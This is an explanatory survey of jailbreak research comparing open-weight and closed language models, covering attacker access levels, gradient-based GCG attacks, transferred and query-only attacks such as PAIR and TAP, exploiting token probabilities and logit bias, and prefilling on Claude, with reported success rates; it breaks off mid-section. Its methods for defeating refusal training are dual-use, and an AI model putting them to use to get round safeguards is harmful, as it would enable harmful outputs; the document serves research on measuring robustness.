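# White-box and black-box access in jailbreak comparisons between open and closed language models

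## What is attacker access, and who has it?

A jailbreak is an input, or a manipulation of how someone runs a language model, that makes the model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers test models by counting how often jailbreaks work, and they often publish the counts in tables that compare models from different developers. The counts depend on both the model and attacker access, which is what the attacker could see and change during the test. Some models are available for anyone to download, inspect and modify. Others run only on a company's servers, and users get little back from them except text.

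### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It may pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most likely token (greedy decoding). With either method, the opening words of an answer affect the probabilities of everything that follows.

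The probabilities come from scores called logits. In course notes from Calvin University, the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, compares that list with a similar one for each word in the vocabulary, and so obtains one logit per word. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If token *i* has logit z_i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

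Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. In the example above, "all" is 4/3 times as probable as "the", so its logit is higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a probability (the log-probability, or "logprob") instead of the probability. The logprob of "all" is about −0.82.

Token probabilities give an attacker much more information than the text alone, because they also show how likely the other tokens were. Suppose one version of a prompt gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.1%, and a second version raises it to 2%. Both will nearly always produce a refusal, so an attacker who reads only a handful of replies will probably see no difference between them. An attacker who can read the probabilities will see a twentyfold improvement after one query to each.

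A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that turn text into logits. Developers set them by training, which relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into a calculation, showing how fast the result would change if that number changed slightly. Lecture slides from Wellesley College compare using gradients to reaching the bottom of a river canyon by following the steepest way down. In training, height stands for the model's prediction error, and the developer changes the weights to reduce it. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use the same mathematics to estimate which changes to the prompt would make a compliant answer more probable. This calculation runs backwards through every layer of the model, so it requires the weights. Without them, an attacker has to estimate the slopes by trying different prompts.

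### Refusal and jailbreaks

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and this objective does not make it refuse harmful requests. Developers add refusal in later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes highly rated kinds of output more probable. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also describes adversarial training, in which developers write attacks and train the model to refuse them. After such training, the model's response to a harmful request is very likely to begin with the first words of a refusal rather than those of a helpful answer.

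The knowledge behind the helpful answer may well still be in the weights. Developers can try to keep it out by filtering the training data, which is separate from teaching a model to refuse, but it is hard to filter datasets as large as leading models need completely. A jailbreak exploits any knowledge that remains by moving the model's output probabilities back towards compliance.

Definitions of a jailbreak differ in what they include. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also includes changes to the model's configuration, such as its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text) or the rule for picking tokens. The wider definition suits a discussion of access better, since only a person who controls how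 the model runs can carry out some manipulations. Retraining goes further because it produces an altered model. Chouldechova and colleagues leave attacks through weights or fine-tuning out of their analysis, saying that these need a different setup.

Refusal training is only part of what protects a commercial product. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, separates defences inside the model from defences around it, such as filters that screen prompts and replies. A provider can run these filters on every request to a closed model, but somebody who downloads a model's weights can choose not to install any. An attack on a closed product may therefore have to get past both the model and its filters, and an outsider who sees only the final text often cannot tell which of the two stopped it.

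### The attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests in a test set for which a judge finds that the attack obtained compliance. If an attack obtains compliance on 40 of 200 requests, its ASR is 40/200, or 20%. Mazeika and colleagues write the measure formally for a single harmful behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* and a target model *f*:

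ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here x_1 to x_N are the prompts the attack method generates, f_T(x_i) is the model's reply of up to T tokens, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Averaging over many behaviours gives the figure reported in a table.

Every symbol in the formula represents a choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that the reply length T alone could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge only checked for certain phrases. The choice of judge matters at least as much. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues had three experts label 100 replies and compared two automatic judges with the majority verdict. GPT-4 matched that verdict on 92% of the replies. A judge that searched for typical refusal phrases matched it on 62% and marked 53% of the failed attacks as successes.

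In the same study, Park and colleagues took finished attacks on 50 harmful requests and sent them, word for word, to Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. One attack succeeded on 1 request (2%) with the default setup and on 29 (58%) with a system prompt that only gave the model a conscientious personality. Nobody had designed that prompt to weaken safety, and the harmful requests still failed every time without an attack. On other models and attacks, the personality prompts often made little difference or lowered the success rate, but a test still has to record whether an attacker can write the system prompt.

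### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model has parameters that can be downloaded, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, inspect and alter it. A closed model can be reached only through its provider's app or application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The same company can release both kinds. OpenAI, best known for closed models, released two open-weight models in August 2025.

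Bengio and colleagues divide access into finer steps: models that no outsider can use, models available through a single app, models available through an API, models that customers can fine-tune through an API, models with downloadable weights, and models released with their training data and code as well. They put Anthropic's Claude 4 on the API step, OpenAI's GPT-5 on the fine-tuning step, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 among the downloadable models. "Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight" because it usually also requires the code and a permissive licence. Of these steps, making the weights downloadable changes the most for an attacker, and the developer cannot reverse it.

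### The levels of access

Security researchers classify attackers by how much of a system they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard terms to AI. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights and gradients. Grey-box access is anything in between. The table below divides this range into five kinds of access and lists what each offers to outsiders, meaning people who neither work for the provider nor have a special arrangement with it.

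| Access | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text replies only (black-box) | The text of each reply | The prompt | Yes | Yes, for ordinary users of the app or API |
| Token probabilities (grey-box) | The text, and how likely the model found certain tokens at each step | The prompt; on some APIs also the scores of chosen tokens | Yes, for the whole vocabulary | Some models, often for the top few tokens only |
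| Control over the answer's opening (grey-box) | The text that follows the opening | The prompt and the first words of the answer | Yes | Some models; others reject the request |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The replies of the retrained model | The model's behaviour, by way of training examples | No API needed: the attacker can retrain the weights directly | Some models, under the provider's rules |
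| Full weights (white-box) | Every parameter, logit and gradient | The prompt, the way the model generates text, and the model itself | Yes | No |

As the two columns on the right show, outsiders have every type of access in the table to an open-weight model from the day it is released. For a closed model, they have only the access in the top row and whatever else the provider has enabled.

Token probabilities are the most common example of such an extra. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) describes OpenAI's API as withholding the parameters but showing users the log-probabilities of the top tokens. Even limited access of this kind can reveal more than the API shows directly. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) considers an API that reveals only the log-probability of the most likely token, but lets the user add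 a fixed amount to the logit of any token. A user can find another token's probability by searching for the smallest addition that makes it the most likely. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, "the" would need an addition of about 0.29 to overtake "all", and from that number and the 0.44 probability of "all", the user can work out that the hidden probability of "the" is 0.33.

In prefilling, the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a page of the company's API documentation, illustrates an ordinary use with a multiple-choice question, where the prefilled opening leaves the model little to write except a letter. Some Anthropic models accept prefilled requests and others return an error. Whoever runs an open-weight model can always prefill its answers, because they decide what text it continues.

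The rows are not strictly ordered from less access to more. An API may permit prefilling but hide token probabilities, or do the reverse. Fine-tuning fits the order least well. Casper and colleagues include the ability to fine-tune in their definition of white-box access, yet a fine-tuning API lets a customer change a closed model deeply without seeing its parameters. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that removed the safety training from a closed model through its fine-tuning API, and another that removed it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. The provider of a closed model can refuse a training job or withdraw the retrained model, but nobody can do this with a downloaded copy. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment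 of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

Access also depends on who the attacker is. A closed developer's own staff can have white-box access to its models, and the developer can give others much of that access without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Someone who stole the weights would have even more freedom, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. The "no" in the bottom right corner of the table therefore applies to outsiders under normal conditions. Most academic researchers who publish jailbreak comparisons are in that position.

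### Why access complicates a comparison

An attacker's level of access usually depends on how the developer released the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) treats the white-box setting as typical of openly released families such as Llama and DeepSeek. A researcher who picks the most informative attack each model permits will use gradients on open-weight models but not on closed ones. Suppose an open-weight model then has an ASR of 60% and a closed model 20%. The 40-point gap could come from weaker refusal training, the gradients, or both, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities, and that the attacker's information and resources are part of what defines the quantity. They give the analogy of a medical trial that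 compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Comparing an open-weight model attacked with gradients to a closed model attacked without them can be misleading in the same way.

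## How do direct, transferred and query-only attacks work?

In a direct attack, the attacker uses gradients to improve a prompt on the same model that the test scores. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so researchers who test closed models usually use one of two other methods. In a transferred attack, the attacker improves the prompt on a different model, the surrogate, and sends the finished prompt to the closed model unchanged. In a query-only attack, the attacker improves the prompt based only on the closed model's text replies.

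### What a direct attack tries to achieve

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known direct attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker adds a string of tokens, usually meaningless to a human reader, after the harmful request. A program then changes the string one token at a time, looking for changes that make a compliant answer more likely.

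To compare two strings, the program needs a number that measures closeness, known as the loss. GCG's loss is the negative log-probability of a target opening, meaning a few words with which a compliant answer might begin. If *r* is the request (with the system prompt and any formatting around it), *s* is the added string and t_1 to t_H are the tokens of the target opening, the loss is

L(s) = −log P(t_1, …, t_H | r, s) = −Σ_i log P(t_i | r, s, t_1, …, t_{i−1})

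A lower loss means a more probable opening. Suppose the target opening has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8, each given the tokens before it. The whole opening has a probability of 0.0004 and a loss of about 7.8. If a new string raises the first probability to 0.02 and doesn't change the others, the loss falls to about 4.8.

Zou and colleagues aimed for an opening, expecting that a model which had begun to comply would carry on. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target because a request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker wrote down might be less likely than others that would serve just as well. It would also fit only one request, whereas the researchers wanted strings that work on many. The first word alone would be too little, because a string could make an agreeable first word likely by getting the model to drop the harmful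 request and do something harmless. The researchers therefore chose openings that also restate the request.

The loss is only a proxy for what the attacker wants, because a reply can begin with the target opening and then turn into a refusal or contain nothing useful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) retested GCG on open-weight models of several sizes and found substantially higher success rates when checking how replies began than when asking GPT-4o to judge their meaning. Even after driving the loss close to zero, a researcher therefore has to let the model write its answer and have a judge read it.

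### How gradients help to choose tokens

Attacks on image classifiers are simpler than attacks on language models in one respect. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, and so can follow the gradient in small steps. Text has nothing halfway between one token and another, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens.

If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the added string has 10, there are 10^50 possible strings and about a million ways to swap a single token of the current string. Calculating the loss for each swap would take a separate forward pass, which is a run of the model from input to output. A million forward passes for every one-token change would be far too slow.

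GCG uses gradients to make a shortlist, an idea that comes from an earlier method called HotFlip. A model first looks up each token's row of numbers (its embedding) in a table, and a lookup has no gradient. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), which uses the technique to study what goes on inside models, explains that a token can instead be written as a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, where its own entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this "one-hot" list by the table gives the same row as the lookup, and multiplication does have a gradient. One backward pass through the model then gives a gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the string.

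The slopes lead to a quick estimate of what each swap would do. If *g_a* is the slope for the current token at some position and *g_v* is the slope for a possible replacement, then

L(after the swap) − L(before the swap) ≈ g_v − g_a

Since g_a is the same for every replacement at that position, the attacker can rank the replacements by g_v alone and shortlist those with the most negative values.

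This is only an estimate because a slope describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a token is a large one. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that such approximations are most accurate close to the starting point, so the effect of a replacement is especially hard to predict when its embedding is far from the current token's. To correct for these errors, GCG takes a random sample from the shortlists for all positions, runs a forward pass on each candidate to calculate its true loss, and keeps the string with the lowest. It then computes new gradients for that string and starts again.

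GCG doesn't use the gradient to make the final choice, so *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces its backward pass with a prediction of the gradient that takes less compute. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because the attack still selects the final candidate by its true loss.

Attackers with the same access can get very different results depending on their search method. AutoPrompt, a predecessor of GCG, also checks several candidates, but only for one position at a time. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the small open-weight model Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings, they succeeded on 88% of the strings with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt.

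The methods have continued to improve. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 descendants of GCG. Some swap tokens as GCG does, some search over continuous values and then convert them back to tokens, and some don't use gradients. *Claudini* gave AI agents a library of these methods and had them write better ones. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. With the same computing budget for each attack, the best existing method got past the model on 47.5% of 40 held-out requests, and the best new method on 80%. Earlier white-box results may well understate how often attacks can succeed.

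### Which steps need the weights?

GCG counts as a white-box attack, but only one of its steps strictly requires the weights.

| Step | Access to the target model |
|---|---|
| Write a target opening for the request | None |
| Find the slope for every token at every position | Weights |
| Calculate the loss of each shortlisted string | Probabilities of the tokens in the target opening |
| Keep the string with the lowest loss | Nothing further |
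| Test the finished string | Text replies |

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses this division. The attack still calculates the true loss on the target model, which is possible through an API that reveals enough about token probabilities. To make the shortlist, it ranks candidates by their loss on a surrogate model that the attacker runs. This places it between a direct and a transferred attack, because the attacker uses the surrogate only to find possible changes and chooses which to keep by the target's own loss.

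Hayase and colleagues then removed the surrogate as well. In this version, the program tries one random replacement at each position, finds the position where the loss fell the most and tries further replacements there. The researchers call such attacks query-only, but the attacker still needs token probabilities to calculate the loss, so someone who can read only text can't carry out either version.

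Other direct attacks use more of the model's internal data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking, includes attention scores (which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token) and hidden representations (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers) among the information available to a white-box attacker. An ordinary text reply contains neither.

### Transferred attacks

In a transferred attack, the attacker picks an open-weight surrogate, runs GCG or a similar method on it, and sends the resulting text to the target. This requires white-box access to the surrogate but only black-box access to the target. The search doesn't use the target, so the attacker learns whether the text works there only after sending it.

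A string that fits one request and one model very closely may be useless elsewhere. Zou and colleagues therefore optimised a single string over several requests and several surrogates at once, minimising the total

L_total(s) = Σ_m Σ_r L_{m,r}(s)

where L_{m,r} is the loss for request *r* on surrogate *m*. The program adds up the gradients as well as the losses, which is straightforward if all the surrogates divide text into the same tokens. It begins with one request and brings in the next when the string works on those already included. The surrogates were versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight chat models.

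The attacker sends text to the target, whose software divides it into tokens again, possibly in different places. This can cause problems even when the target and surrogate are the same model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Their program discards any string whose tokens change when it converts them to text and back. A different model may still divide the remaining strings differently, but Zou and colleagues found that some of their strings worked on models with quite different tokens.

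The label "GCG" can refer to either a direct or a transferred attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) includes GCG in its black-box tests under the heading "white-box transferable", since the attacker uses gradients only from a surrogate. GCG results for a closed model are normally of this kind, but those for an open-weight model may come from a direct attack.

#### Why a string might carry over

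Vicuna's developers trained it on outputs from ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may be why their strings worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. This is plausible, but the companies' models also differed in their safety training and many other ways.

A more general explanation for transfer is that models represent text in similar ways internally. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this explanation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight models, or 380 ordered pairs. They measured the similarity of two models by how far they agreed on which of 10,000 harmless prompts were closest to each other. They also ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Highly similar pairs never showed weak transfer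 by this measure, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

A correlation like this could have other causes, such as two models coming from the same developer, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. They trained a surrogate to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests, mixing in some of the surrogate's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. The surrogate became more similar to the target, and jailbreaks optimised on it worked better on the target than those optimised on the original surrogate, which makes a causal link more credible. All the targets were open-weight, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on a commercial product. But it suggests that an attacker could use black-box access to improve a surrogate without sending the target any harmful requests.

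Models with a common ancestor are likely to be the most similar. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. For a family based on Llama-2-7B-Chat, simple classifiers that read the pretrained model's internal representations predicted whether a jailbreak would transfer to an unseen family member with around 75% accuracy or more. If a company builds a closed product on an open-weight model, an attacker may therefore have a very good surrogate.

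Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what a successful string does inside a model. They used a "refusal direction", which is the model's average internal state on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Earlier research had shown that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and that subtracting it reduces refusals of harmful ones. Ball and colleagues measured the push of a string as

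push = a_0 · v − a_s · v

where *v* is the refusal direction, a_0 is the model's internal state on the request alone and a_s is its state with the string added. They generated 10,000 strings for each of four open-weight models. Strings with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that lay less far along the refusal direction to begin with were easier targets. Whether two requests had similar meanings mattered much less. Some strings even failed on the request they were made for and worked on others.

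#### Why it might not

Further optimisation can make a string less effective against closed models. Zou and colleagues tracked their strings during the search and found that success on the closed models rose in the first half, as the loss on the surrogates fell, but then began to decline as the search continued. The string was probably adapting to peculiarities of the surrogates that the closed models didn't share.

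Transfer between two models can also work better in one direction than in the other. Ball and colleagues found that strings made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's strings did on Llama. A string that only just overcomes weak refusal training may not overcome stronger training in another model. Hayase and colleagues add that the attacker needs a good surrogate, and that Vicuna was not a good one for Anthropic's Claude. They also note that transferred strings rarely make a target produce one exact output.

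The provider can also make transferred attacks fail. A filter that measures how improbable a text is can easily catch a nonsense string, and a developer can train a model against published strings. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) suggest such updates as one possible reason why GCG strings transferred poorly in their tests. A transferred attack may therefore fail because the target has strong refusal training, because it differs from the surrogate, or because a filter caught the string. There are fewer possible explanations when a direct attack fails, though a poor search is still one of them.

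### Query-only attacks

A query-only attack replaces the gradient with a second language model that writes prompts. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced a widely used version called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model, which has instructions describing the goal, writes a prompt.
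2. The target model receives the prompt and replies.
3. A judge, usually another language model, reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the jailbreak succeeded.
4. If it failed, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the judge's score, and writes a new prompt.

In PAIR, the attacker model has access to all its earlier attempts, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. Several of these exchanges can run in parallel. PAIR only needs to send the target prompts and read its answers, so it works on both closed and open-weight models. The prompts are ordinary sentences, so a filter for improbable text is less likely to stop them.

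Mehrotra and colleagues extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of each current prompt. An evaluator model discards those that no longer ask for the same thing as the original request. The program sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search. Otherwise, the highest-scoring prompts go into the next round. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no discarding.

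Both additions raised the success rate when Mehrotra and colleagues attacked GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with an average of 22.5 queries to the target. Without discarding, it succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 queries. With only one variation per round, it succeeded on 48%, even though the researchers repeated that version 40 times and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked.

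#### What the attacker learns from a reply

A text reply can contain useful hints: a refusal may mention which part of the request caused it, and a partial answer shows that the prompt is worth refining. A capable attacker model can use these hints to change its whole approach, which GCG can't do by replacing tokens one at a time. But the reply doesn't include token probabilities. In the three-token example above, the new string raised the probability of the compliant opening from 0.04% to 0.8%. Even with the new string, an attacker who sees only replies would need an average of 125 of them to see that opening once, and would never see it with greedy decoding.

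The judge's score doesn't fill this gap, since the judge reads the same text. Hofer and colleagues, who used a ten-point scale in their version of TAP, note that it gives credit for partial progress and so gives the attacker more information than a check of whether the attack succeeded. But the score can reflect only progress that is visible in the reply, so two flat refusals will get about the same score, however much the probabilities behind them differ.

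A judge's mistakes can also misdirect the search. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. They chose Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, because it mistook only 7% of failed attempts for jailbreaks, but it missed 47% of the real ones. With a judge like this, an attack will often discard a prompt that has already worked. The loss in GCG has no comparable error because it is calculated exactly from the model's own probabilities, although it measures only the opening of the reply.

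Results also vary with the attacker model. Hofer and colleagues found that more capable attacker models wrote more effective injections, and that models with strong safety training sometimes refused to write any. The result of a query-only attack therefore depends on the attacker, judge and target models, although researchers usually mean to measure only the target.

### How much does one query reveal?

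The table below uses the same example string of 10 tokens and vocabulary of 100,000. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Operation | What the attacker learns about the target | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack: one backward pass | A slope for every token at every position | 1,000,000 numbers |
| Direct attack: one forward pass | The loss of one string | 1 number |
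| Query-only attack: one prompt | One text reply, which a judge turns into a score | At most 1 bit from a yes or no, or 3.3 bits from a ten-point score, plus any hints in the text |
| Transferred attack: one step of the search | Nothing, because the slopes and losses come from the surrogate | 0 |

The score usually provides much less information than the maximum. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker can predict the judge's "no" with near certainty, so the verdict provides only 0.08 bits on average.

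The slopes all come from multiplying the embedding table by a shorter list of slopes for each position, so if an embedding has 4,000 numbers, at most 40,000 of the million are independent. They are also only estimates of what a swap would do. Hayase and colleagues call the gradient "a rather weak signal", and in their experiments an attacker who had the true loss could do without a surrogate by making moderately more queries. But they add that GCG already uses a lot of resources, and that without gradients it could need too many to be practical unless the search were more efficient.

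Published query counts are hard to compare for the same reason. Chao and colleagues report that GCG uses about 256,000 queries per request and PAIR a few dozen per success on most models. A GCG query is a forward pass on the attacker's own hardware that returns one number, the loss, while a PAIR query is a message to the target that returns a whole reply. PAIR's count also excludes the computation done by the attacker model and the judge. Its lower count probably comes mostly from what the attacker model already knows about persuasive language, so it isn't evidence that a text reply reveals more about the target's probabilities than a loss does.

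Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to measure the value of information while keeping the attack the same. In their theory, an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs a number of queries roughly proportional to

N ≈ log_2(1/ε) / I

where *I* is the number of bits that one query reveals about whether the attack succeeds. With ε at 1%, an attacker would need about 660 queries at 0.01 bits each and about 66 at 0.1 bits each. In experiments on seven models, attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the text of the answers and about a hundred when the attacker also saw logits. Those are rounded figures for three types of attack, of which jailbreaking was only one, so the tenfold saving is best read as an order of magnitude.

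Seeing the logits reduced the number of queries only in attacks that adapt to the model's output. Kaneko and Baldwin also tested an attack that kept paraphrasing a request until one version worked. This attack didn't use the logits, so seeing them didn't reduce the number of queries it needed.

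## What do the interfaces of closed models expose?

Only someone with a model's weights can compute its gradients, but closed models sometimes give customers other kinds of access. OpenAI has let customers read token probabilities and retrain some of its models. Anthropic has let them write the opening of the model's answer. Access differs between models from the same company, and sometimes between customers, and both companies have changed their rules several times since 2023. Two tests of closed models may therefore give attackers quite different access.

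### Token probabilities

OpenAI began returning token probabilities for its chat models in December 2023. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used these probabilities to guide an attack. They wrote a prompt template that could hold any harmful request, added a string of tokens, and changed the string at random, keeping a change if it raised the log-probability of an agreeable first word. This method, random search, requires no gradients. To save queries, they often began with a string that had already worked on an easier request.

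The test used 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as the judge, scored the reply 10 out of 10. On GPT-4 Turbo, the template succeeded on 28% of requests alone and 96% with the search. On GPT-4o, the standard template never worked and the search barely helped. A template rewritten for that model succeeded on 72%, and adding the search raised this to 100%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded on every request, so using the probabilities could not raise the success rate.

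The 68-point rise on GPT-4 Turbo probably overstates how much the probabilities helped, because the search also gave the attacker many more attempts. In their own tests, Mehrotra and colleagues reached 84% on GPT-4 Turbo using only the model's text replies.

OpenAI's API reported only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. This did little to stop the attack, since a suitable prompt could usually bring the agreeable word into the top 20. Noise in the log-probabilities was a bigger obstacle. They varied even when Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with every setting that controls randomness fixed. Random search depends on detecting small improvements, so this much noise will sometimes lead it to keep a change that did nothing. This made OpenAI's models somewhat harder to attack, although the noise was unrelated to their refusal training.

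Anthropic didn't offer token probabilities for the Claude models in the 2024 study, and its published list of request parameters for the current API doesn't include them. OpenAI has become more restrictive. By July 2025, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed token probabilities as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On the more recent GPT-5.4, OpenAI allows token probabilities only if the user turns reasoning off. Anyone repeating the 2024 attack on GPT-5.4 therefore has to turn reasoning off, and the result may not hold when it is on.

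### Logit bias and sampling controls

Some APIs also let users change the probabilities. Microsoft describes logit bias as a number from −100 to 100 that the API adds to the logit of a chosen token before picking the next one. If the token's probability is *p* without the bias and *p′* with a bias of *b*, the softmax formula gives

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^b × p / (1 − p)

A bias of b multiplies the token's odds by e^b. If a compliant first word has a probability of 0.1%, a bias of 5 multiplies its odds by about 148 and raises its probability to 12.9%. A bias near either end of the range practically forces or bans the token. Because the bias applies throughout the answer, it is a clumsy way to control how the answer begins.

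Logit bias was more useful for uncovering hidden probabilities. If the compliant word had a probability of 0.1%, too low to appear among the top 20, a bias of 5 could bring it onto the list at 12.9%. The attacker could then divide its odds by 148 to recover the original probability. This worked as long as the API added the bias before calculating the reported probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that OpenAI changed the API so that the bias no longer affected the reported log-probabilities. The change disabled two published attacks, including one by Hayase and colleagues, and required no retraining.

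The change may not have blocked every way to recover token probabilities. If logit bias still affects which token the model picks, the search method from *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* should still work, though it takes several queries for each probability, while reading the number from a list takes one. Neither method was possible on the reasoning models in Microsoft's 2025 list, because those models didn't accept logit bias at all.

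A more familiar control is temperature, the number by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax. Values above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely. If a model had only two possible openings, a refusal at 99% and compliance at 1%, a temperature of 2 would raise compliance to about 9%. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, released in April and May 2026, return an error if a user sets the temperature or either of two related controls to a non-default value. This limits attackers, but it stops researchers from using a temperature of zero to make their results easier to repeat.

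### Prefilling on Claude

Unlike OpenAI's API, Anthropic's API in 2024 did not return token probabilities, but it let customers prefill the model's answer, which OpenAI's generally did not. An attacker who can prefill the answer can write an agreeable opening directly instead of searching for a prompt that makes the model produce one.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried two attacks on each of six Claude models, using the same 50 requests and the same judge as for OpenAI's models. In the transfer attack, they used GPT-4's token probabilities to optimise a string against GPT-4, then sent the string to Claude. In the prefilling attack, they combined their prompt template with a prefilled opening to Claude's reply and did no search.

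| Model | Success with a string transferred from GPT-4 | Success with a prefilled opening |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100% (less reliable) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

Claude 3 Opus is the clearest case. The transferred attack alone had a success rate of zero, but the model complied with every request after a prefilled opening. Claude 2.1 shows the same pattern, but its 100% success rate is weaker evidence because it took up to 100 attempts per request, and a manual check of the replies found that GPT-4 had marked several failures as successes.

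In earlier tests by Chao and colleagues, GCG and PAIR each succeeded on only 4% of requests to Claude 2.0, which complied every time in the later tests. A closed model's low score can mean that its refusal training is strong or that nobody adapted the attack to its interface.

Open-weight models can also look safer than they are when an attack suits them poorly. For example, R2D2's developers trained it specifically to resist GCG, which succeeded on only 6% of requests when Mazeika and colleagues tested the model. A prompt with a different structure succeeded on 90% in tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues. The two studies used different requests and judges, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that no single method worked well on every model, and they recommend combining fixed attacks with ones adapted to each target. Adapting an attack to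 a closed model includes checking what its API allows.

### How much difference can a prefilled opening make?

Far more evidence on prefilling comes from open-weight models, where researchers can always do it. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight model settings on 179 harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 strategies for writing an opening, with five variants of each, giving 115 prefilled attempts per request. They also sent each request 115 times without prefilling, to separate the effect of prefilling from the effect of trying more often.

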